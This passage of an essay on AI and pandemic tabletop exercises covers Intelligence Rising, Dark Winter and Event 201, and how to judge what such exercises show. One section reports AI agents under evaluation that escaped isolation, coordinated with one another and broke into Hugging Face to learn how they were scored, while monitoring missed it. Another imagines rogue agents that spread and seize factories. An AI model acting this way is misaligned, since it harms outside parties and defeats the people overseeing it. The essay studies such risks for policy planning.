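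2. **Policy actions.** Each team chooses two actions, which can be public or secret. They are open-ended, so a government might tax a company, impose export controls or order a cyberattack. The limit of two forces players to decide what deserves their attention.
3. **Research allocation.** Teams assign their AI researchers to projects on a "technology tree", a chart showing which technologies a team must develop before it can start on others. They can also develop products from technologies they already have, and they can keep their research secret.
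4. **Adjudication.** All teams commit to their moves before learning what the others have done. The facilitator then works out the results together and announces them, telling only the team concerned about anything secret.

Every team has a budget and scores for "hard power", "soft power" and "cyber power". The players' actions change these numbers, and the facilitator uses them in deciding which later actions succeed. In the version that Avin and colleagues describe, a team determines the result of a research project by rolling one die for each unit of "talent" it assigns. That version also has a "world chaos" score for instability, which can rise when AI causes harm or distracts governments from other problems.

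In this illustrative turn, with invented moves and odds, it is 2030. The American and Chinese governments agree to keep AI out of nuclear command, and the American company promises its government that it will slow down its most advanced research. The US team spends its two policy actions on the agreement and on subsidies for chip factories, which leaves none for computer security. China uses one action on the agreement and the other to secretly steal the American company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The company has four units of talent. Each unit assigned to a new technology gives one die roll, and a single five or six is enough for a breakthrough, so two units give a 56% chance and four give 80%. The company secretly assigns all four. The facilitator compares the two sides' cyber power and rolls the dice, and both the theft and the research succeed. At the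 start of the next turn, everyone hears that the nuclear agreement is in force. Only the company learns of its breakthrough and only China learns that its theft succeeded, so the US government believes that things are going well.

The debrief matters more here than in a scripted meeting because the players have seen only part of the story. The facilitator reveals the secrets, and the players discuss how well they pursued their aims and record any disagreement with the facilitator's rulings.

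Those rulings are the hardest part of the game to trust. A facilitator may have minutes to decide whether an unusual plan would work. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *thoughts on ai safety megagame design*, a player who had taken part in two games wanted accurate responses to creative strategies and felt that both games relied on quick, improvised calls. One was a wargame of more than six hours by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario. The other took an hour and a half, and the player thought they had learned about as much from it.

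Some wargames have a "white cell", one or more people whose only job is to adjudicate, so that players are less likely to suspect the facilitator of steering the result. This is sensible if an organizer wants to publish findings, though it takes more staff. Language models could adjudicate too, but Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that players may be unable to see how a model reached its ruling and that the rulings may escalate a conflict. Matlin argues that no wargame using language models should inform policy without a safety case that others can audit.

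### What the facilitators learned from 43 games

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. An elicitation expert asked three senior facilitators a structured set of questions about which insights decision-makers need to hear about the next ten years of AI, which storylines and strategies kept coming up, and how running the game had changed the facilitators' own views.

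The facilitators helped design the game, ruled on the players' moves and then helped write the study. An earlier version of the study, by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), shows that only 17 of the games had documentation forms, so the lessons from the other 26 depend on memory. The study is good evidence of what three well-informed people came to regard as typical, but it doesn't reliably show how often anything happened.

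Most of the players already knew the field. According to the introductory slides, they were invited for their background in developing or regulating AI, and CSER mentions AI doctoral students and leading AI laboratories among the game's users. Such players understand the technology, but many will have read about AI races before playing and may act out what they have read. Avin and colleagues also found that most players had some idea of what matters to a US president, but not of what matters to the head of a technology company or an AI laboratory.

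The race between companies is the best known of the twelve recurring patterns in the 2024 version. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society drastically and almost irreversibly. But the designers set out to simulate race-like conditions and made talent scarce to create competition, so the game can't be used to predict whether companies will race. The players' behavior within the race is more informative, because no rule required a company to promise safety and then neglect it.

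Theft of model weights was also common. A score for cyber power encourages players to use it, but espionage had already come up in the free-form games, so the scoring system is probably not the whole explanation. Companies and governments also formed blocs along national lines, a pattern that is easier to attribute to the game's design. The game had two countries and a company from each, so pairing by country was the obvious choice. A game with a European government or a company operating in both countries might go differently. Avin and colleagues had also seen stable alliances between governments in the early games.

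Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that governments tended to make policy late and that cooperation was rare, although good outcomes usually depended on it. The rules may contribute to the delay, because a team gets two policy actions for every two years, while a real government can work on dozens of problems at once. The earlier paper is more useful to a designer on cooperation because it reports that agreements were easier to reach when they began early, when players were inclined to be helpful, or when everyone recognized a common threat, such as an unsafe technology close to completion. An organizer could test this by introducing the same accident in the second turn of some games and the fifth turn of others.

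All these lessons came from a game whose purpose was to teach. CSER lists its aims as making transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, passing on lessons from research on AI governance, and studying how the players think. A facilitator makes dozens of small rulings in an afternoon, and even an honest one who believes that races are dangerous and cooperation is essential may favor outcomes that support that belief. Dark Winter had a similar problem, since its findings closely matched its goals, but readers can see from its script what the organizers decided in advance. A game that depends on a facilitator's rulings leaves a comparable record only if someone carefully logs each move, the odds and the reason for the result.

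In 2020 Avin and colleagues apologized for the game's pace. They had deliberately sped up AI progress, partly for drama and partly to fit great changes into a political world that players would recognize, and they warned players about this bias in every debrief. Four years later, Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that the accelerated progress had turned out to be more accurate than their own expectations. This counts in the game's favor, but it doesn't show that the rest of the game is accurate, because the pace was an assumption rather than something players discovered. Still, a designer should hesitate before removing a development from a scenario merely because it seems to come too soon.

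### Choosing between a script and a game

Avin and colleagues take three conditions for using role-play from a 1996 essay by the policy scholar Edward Parson: the main outcomes depend on how several parties' decisions interact, the available choices are unclear or poorly known, and many complex organizations may have to work together. They add two conditions from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, that people expect large changes and that the decision-makers are in conflict. Parson also thought the stakes should be high enough to justify the expense, and the problem too complex for standard decision-making methods.

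The condition about interacting decisions is the most useful for choosing a format. A virus doesn't respond to offers or threats, and organizers can estimate its spread beforehand, so a script can represent it reasonably well. The same is true of the AI agents in RAND's Robot Insurgency, which communicate with nobody. A race between the United States and China is different because China's actions depend on what it thinks the United States is doing. If the organizers script China's response, the players learn what the organizers think China would do. A person playing China, however, may accept a deal the organizers thought impossible or break one they thought safe.

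Adjudication adds less when the result depends on technology. Suppose a team tries to stop a rogue AI by isolating its data centers. Nobody knows how well that would work, so the facilitator has to guess, and the guess determines whether the team succeeds in the game. A scripted scenario contains similar guesses, but everyone can read them in advance. Game organizers can get some of this benefit by publishing the odds for technical events before play and improvising rulings only for moves that nobody foresaw.

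A scripted meeting is better for finding out what officials would want to know, which powers they lack and which assumptions divide them. It also makes groups easier to compare, which was one reason RAND rejected a wargame in 1993. Avin and colleagues had trouble finding patterns in free-form play, which supports this. A game is better for finding out how a plan might fail once other people respond to it, including who would cheat on an agreement, what would make a government attack a rival's laboratory, and when a company would stop cooperating with its own government. It can suggest answers that nobody had considered, but a single game can't show how likely they are.

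In the European cabinet exercise, for instance, a script was the right way to see how officials would cope with the competitor's open-weight model. An organizer who wanted to know what might persuade the competitor to hold it back would need someone to play that company.

The designers of Intelligence Rising don't appear to have borrowed from the pandemic exercises. Dark Winter, Clade X and Event 201 are all missing from the references of both the 2020 paper and the 2024 study, where the only item connected with pandemics is about supply chains. The designers trace their method to military wargames, business games and scenario planning. They do cite a RAND report from the 1990s on computer security, which came out of a "Day After" exercise, but only as an example of a wargame about cyber operations. Even so, several of the Johns Hopkins design choices would work in a game of this kind:

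| Johns Hopkins design choice | Use in an adjudicated game |
|---|---|
| Private memos to individual players (Dark Winter) | Useful as they are. Teams can trade the information, hide it or lie about it. |
| Written options with arguments for and against (Dark Winter) | Useful for beginners. Avin and colleagues saw players with too many research choices pick at random. Players should still be free to propose other moves. |
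| Organizers who brief the players in character (Dark Winter) | Useful, provided that the person who adjudicates does not also argue for one of the options. |
| A president who decides offstage (Clade X) | Suitable for countries without a team, but not for anyone whose choices the organizers want to study. |
| Players in their own professional roles (Event 201) | Especially useful for the company teams, whose roles many players know little about. |
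| News recorded in advance (Event 201) | Suitable for the opening and for outside events. Later news has to report what the players did. |
| A public livestream (Clade X) | Difficult, because several negotiations happen at once and some moves are secret. Organizers could broadcast the debrief instead. |

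## Judging what an exercise has shown

An organizer might claim that the players learned something, that the exercise revealed a gap in preparedness, that it changed policy, or that it predicted later events. Each claim needs different evidence. Players' ratings are weak evidence of learning and no evidence of predictive accuracy, and an exercise whose central assumption is wrong can still influence a government.

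### Learning and gaps

RAND's study of 31 public health exercises is most convincing about gaps in preparedness. The exercises took place in 13 states and usually began with one or a few unexplained cases of disease. According to *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, nearly all the health departments struggled with the same things. Many had no reliable way to reach doctors outside hospitals. Officials disagreed about who should collect laboratory samples, and in a few places the police were surprised to learn that transporting the samples was their job. Plans for extra hospital capacity failed under modest questioning. One participant said they had tents and beds but not the people to staff them.

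An exercise can establish that an organization has a gap when the players supply the facts about it. If they find that their health department doesn't have doctors' phone numbers, for example, anyone can check this afterward. In Dark Winter, however, the players learned from a briefing that hospitals had no surge capacity, so the exercise could not establish that gap.

The World Health Organization (WHO) found similar gaps when it helped four countries test their national pandemic plans in 2022 and 2023. In *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, Chugh, Akande and colleagues (2024) report that many players in Costa Rica didn't know the national strategy for communicating health risks. In the Cook Islands, players couldn't work out whether animal or human health officials would lead the early response to a virus that had come from cats.

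The evidence on learning is weaker. The RAND researchers relied on participants' evaluations, the facilitators' after-action reports and their own discussions. They never exercised the same department twice and had no comparison group. They thought departments performed much better in the later years, but these were not the departments they had exercised earlier, and federal money had been paying for preparedness throughout. The researchers called for reliable measures of performance and for repeat exercises to see whether the fixes had worked. Seventeen years later, Chugh and colleagues still judged the benefit of exercises by what participants said. Both studies show that people find exercises useful, but not that an agency handles a real emergency better after one.

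Organizers of AI exercises could judge their results better with little extra effort, especially if they repeat a scenario as RAND does. They could have each player write down their advice before the discussion, after it and six months later. They could also give half the groups a playbook from earlier sessions and ask outside experts to score every group's decisions without knowing which groups had the playbook.

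### How one assumption produced a million deaths

The million deaths projected in Dark Winter's last briefing came from the designers' assumptions that the attack infected 3,000 people and that each case infected ten more. The next three uncontrolled generations of infection therefore had 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million cases. If each case had infected three people instead, they would have had 9,000, 27,000 and 81,000. With a 30% death rate, the last generation has about 900,000 deaths at the higher infection rate and 24,000 at the lower.

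The designers based the rate on 34 European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973. In *Unprepared*, a book on global health emergencies, Lakoff writes that they chose a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia as their model because its rate would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely. According to Barrett (2006), in *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972*, a pilgrim returning from Mecca infected about 11 people in that outbreak. But he infected none of the 37 passengers on his bus or the 21 members of his household.

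The Yugoslav outbreak ended after about 175 cases and 18 million vaccinations. Dark Winter's designers copied its fast start but not its end. Barrett, an anthropologist, adds that 71% of the cases were in Kosovo, a poor region with 5% of the population, few good clinics and many unvaccinated people. The rate of spread therefore partly reflected local conditions. Dark Winter's players weren't told about those conditions or about outbreaks that health workers had contained quickly, and they didn't know what rate of spread the designers had assumed.

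In Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*, J. Michael Lane, who had directed smallpox eradication at the CDC, objected to the transmission rate. In his experience a patient rarely infected more than two or three people, because patients become infectious only when symptoms appear and by then are usually too ill to leave bed. He called the assumption that nobody would effectively isolate the sick "totally unrealistic". The historical record mostly supports him. *Transmission Patterns of Smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War. The median number of infections per case in the first generation was two, with a range of 0 to 38, and most outbreaks had fewer than five cases.

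The designers had some scientific support too. CIDRAP's *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* describes a study by Gani and Leach, who estimated four to six infections per case in a modern industrialized country. They thought the rate might briefly reach 10 to 12 before doctors recognized the disease and hospitals took precautions. A rate of ten is therefore defensible for the first weeks, but much harder to defend for later generations of cases, when the whole country knows about the outbreak and health workers are isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts.

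An interviewee identified as "RL", evidently the designer Randy Larsen, gave a different defense in Offgrid's *Operation Dark Winter*. He remembered the rate as three, but said it was irrelevant because the exercise was meant to see whether the United States was prepared. Whether the rate matters depends on which of the exercise's findings is being judged.

The vaccine shortage would probably have occurred even at a transmission rate much lower than ten. Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001), in *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*, used a rate of three, which they considered well above the historical average. In their model, an attack that infects 100 people leads to about 4,200 cases even with quarantine and vaccination. Past outbreaks took a median of 2,155 vaccine doses per case, so the government would need about nine million doses. Dark Winter's attack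 was 30 times as large, and the model scales in proportion, so the government would need about 270 million doses but had only 12 million. This estimate is very rough, since past outbreaks took anywhere from 9 to more than 100,000 doses per case.

Dark Winter's million deaths depend on the assumed transmission rate. Meltzer and colleagues found that this rate mattered more than any other number in their model. Starting with ten cases and no countermeasures, a rate of 1.5 gives 2,190 cases after 180 days, while a rate of 3 gives 2.2 million. People could fairly safely use Dark Winter to show that the country had too little vaccine, but those who cited its death toll were mostly repeating an assumption.

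The organizers of Atlantic Storm, a later smallpox exercise, used a transmission rate of three. Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* quotes one of them as saying that this was "a big enough problem as it is". The lower rate did little to weaken the exercise, because the players still had to argue about whom to vaccinate and which countries would share their vaccine.

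AI scenarios contain similar numbers, such as how fast a rogue agent copies itself or how many months a country needs to catch up with a rival. Before publishing, organizers should work through the scenario again with a less dramatic value and report which findings still hold. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, for example, the government would still need to identify the attacker if the agents spread slowly, but it might not need to shut down whole networks.

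### Did Dark Winter change policy?

Lakoff writes that Vice President Dick Cheney, Homeland Security Secretary Tom Ridge and congressional leaders received briefings on Dark Winter, and Scientific American reports that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld referred to the exercise several times. Barrett writes that the briefings brought support for a national smallpox vaccination campaign, but his only reference for this is the website SourceWatch.

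Dark Winter's effect is hard to isolate because of its timing. The September 11 attacks came less than three months later, and the first anthrax letter arrived about three weeks after the attacks. Until then, biological terrorism had been a subject for "narrow policy circles", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism*. Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine, says that few people heard about the exercise at first and most of those who did weren't terribly alarmed. Cheney watched the tapes and asked for a briefing only after September 11. The Bush administration announced its vaccination program in December 2002, while preparing for war with Iraq, which gave it another reason to worry about smallpox.

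Most plausibly, the attacks made officials want to act, and Dark Winter gave them a vivid story, a list of problems and experts to call. This influence suggests that an exercise is most useful if its materials are ready when a crisis makes people pay attention, but it doesn't show that the government would have behaved differently without the exercise. Better evidence would be a decision made before September 11, or an internal document citing Dark Winter as the reason for a particular choice.

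An exercise can also influence policy without improving it. The government planned to vaccinate 10.5 million people in phases, using a vaccine that occasionally kills. Lane wanted to vaccinate about 40,000 emergency workers in advance and then only the contacts of actual patients. The number of people actually vaccinated was much closer to his figure. If the exercise's high transmission rate helped persuade officials to aim for millions, its influence did some harm.

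Dark Winter's effect on later exercises is easier to trace. After it, Hamre told Congress that the country would need "many more exercises", and Lakoff notes that the CDC later paid RAND to design and run a national program of them.

### Can role-play forecast decisions?

Experiments by the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong give the best reason to think that role-play can predict what people decide in real conflicts. In *Role Thinking* (2011), they described nine real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover bid, and asked people to choose from a list what the parties had decided. Random guesses would have been right 28% of the time. Students who worked alone and tried to imagine themselves in each role were right 33% of the time, and naval postgraduates, whom the researchers counted as experts, were right 31% of the time. When groups of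 students took the roles and negotiated with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

This supports games such as Intelligence Rising more than RAND's Day After sessions, where nobody plays the other side. It also counts against the common practice of asking a panel of experts what a rival would do, because expertise without interaction added almost nothing.

The experiments, however, tested one decision at a time and gave participants a short list of answers that included the right one. An AI game covering ten years involves dozens of decisions, along with guesses about technology. If players had an independent 60% chance of getting each of ten decisions right, they would get all ten right about 0.6% of the time. A designer who wants a forecast should choose one decision, such as whether China would accept inspections of its data centers under stated conditions,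 have many groups play it, and publish how often each outcome occurred. The story of a whole game is useful for other purposes, but nobody should read it as a forecast.

### Clade X and Event 201 after COVID-19

Much of what the two exercises described happened in 2020. People with mild symptoms spread a respiratory virus, governments closed borders, hospitals ran out of protective equipment and false information circulated widely. Event 201 featured a coronavirus, a sensible choice after SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases. Specialists had known about most of the other problems long before 2018. The match shows that the designers knew their subject, but it is weaker evidence that running the exercises revealed anything the designers could not have written in a memo.

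Their numbers were less accurate. Event 201's pandemic killed 65 million people in 18 months, while WHO estimated about 15 million excess deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. Event 201 and Clade X were also too pessimistic about vaccines, which their designers expected to take at least a year. Britain began vaccinating the public on December 8, 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Clade X's organizers did make faster vaccine development a policy goal. But when designers fix the date of a technical breakthrough, players can't explore how to bring it forward. AI scenarios that assume no defense will arrive in time have the same weakness.

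Political leadership was a more serious omission. President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in March 2020 that he had wanted to play the virus down, and he often contradicted his own health officials in public. In Clade X the president stayed offstage, and the players were experienced people who took the briefings seriously. Event 201 had no head of government. Organizers usually invite thoughtful people, who tend to play thoughtful leaders. The choice of players is therefore an assumption about how governments behave, and it can affect the outcome as much as the assumed transmission rate. Organizers of an AI exercise could privately instruct one player to deny the problem until after an election.

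The exercises failed even though the gaps in preparedness were known. Dark Winter's organizers warned about hospital capacity in 2001, RAND's researchers found that plans for it were superficial between 2003 and 2006, and Clade X's organizers again called for a plan in 2018. In the same month as Clade X, the White House merged the NSC's global health security office into other parts of the staff. In 2019 the US health department ran its own influenza exercise, Crimson Contagion. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that the exercise's draft report had described a lack of funding and confusion over who was in charge.

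A one-day exercise can reveal a gap, but closing it takes years of spending on something that may never be needed, and someone whose job is to close it. Event 201's recommendations did not assign tasks to particular officials, so nobody was accountable for ignoring them. They also came out when the virus was already spreading. The WHO exercises ended better because each country left with specific next steps, such as updating a named plan or reviving a dormant commission.

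### The false claim that Event 201 planned the pandemic

In January 2020, social media users began to claim that Event 201 had predicted COVID-19, or that its hosts had planned it. The exercise had featured a coronavirus, involved a famous billionaire's foundation and taken place only weeks before the outbreak, and these coincidences were easy to present as evidence. The Center replied on January 24 that it had made no prediction, that the scenario was fictional, and that its figures for the invented virus did not resemble those for the real one. The claim persisted, but the coincidences are not evidence of foreknowledge or planning, because people rehearse for the disasters they consider likely, and some of those disasters then happen.

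The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security now opens its web page on Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise, with a notice that the scenario and modeling inputs were fictional. The Center also describes the exercise there as a teaching and training resource. Such notices help honest readers, but a realistic news clip can circulate without the web page. Organizers of AI exercises should put the word "fictional" permanently on every frame of video and every page of a mock memo.

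The risk is greater for AI in one respect, because the companies that fund, host or play in some of these exercises may also cause the next incident. A scenario that names a real company will look suspicious if that company later has a similar accident. Organizers can prepare by publishing, before anything happens, who paid for the exercise, who wrote the scenario and why they chose it. Keeping the exercise private would be a poor alternative, since a leaked private exercise looks worse than a public one. Organizers should also not advertise a resemblance as proof that they predicted the incident, since that too mistakes resemblance for foreknowledge.

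### What the Hugging Face break-in tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

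The Hugging Face break-in is a partial test of Robot Insurgency, which RAND published nine months earlier. It confirms one premise of the scenario, that AI agents can work together to attack an outside organization without being told to. It also supports the RAND players' demand for fast tracing and close contact with AI companies, because for several days even the developer didn't know who the attacker was, and the answer came from inside the company. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected, and found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on July 20. A designer could use this in a scenario by having a company ask the government for help against an attack that turns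 out to come from its own agents.

The incident leaves most of the exercise untested. Nobody died, no cabinet had to decide whether to blame China, and no government had to switch off infrastructure. RAND's fictional agents spread around the world and took over factories, while the real ones were trying to pass a test. The investigation also can't settle whether Intelligence Rising's facilitators are right about companies neglecting safety, because OpenAI could redact non-public information and set a scope that left out its own investigation and planned remedies. Forlini reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert its researchers. That is consistent with what the facilitators say, but one failure at one company doesn't show how companies behave in a race.

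One of the investigators, a specialist, later wrote an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, so a scenario that got the general danger right deserves some credit. But RAND has run nine AI scenarios, and counting only the one that resembles a real event would be misleading. The most useful correction for designers is the motive. A scenario in which agents cause serious harm while trying to get a good score would be less dramatic than a robot uprising, and players might find it harder to recognize as an emergency.

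### A checklist for after-action reports

1. **Source of each finding.** Did the players bring it up, or did the organizers put it in a briefing?
2. **Effect of the players' choices.** Could the players have prevented the bad outcome? If not, the outcome says nothing about their decisions.
3. **Critical assumptions.** Which number or technical guess drives the story, where did it come from, and which findings survive a milder value?
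4. **Players.** Who chose them, and whose behavior is missing, such as a rival government, a reluctant company or a reckless leader?
5. **Repetition.** How many groups played, how much did the scenario change between runs, and how many groups raised each point?
6. **Learning.** Did anyone measure what players could do before and after, or only ask whether they had found the day useful?
7. **Gaps.** Can someone confirm the gap outside the exercise, and who has to close it by when?
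8. **Policy influence.** Which decision changed, who says the exercise was the reason, and what else happened at the time?
9. **Foresight.** Did the organizers write down a forecast beforehand, and do they also count the scenarios that never came true?
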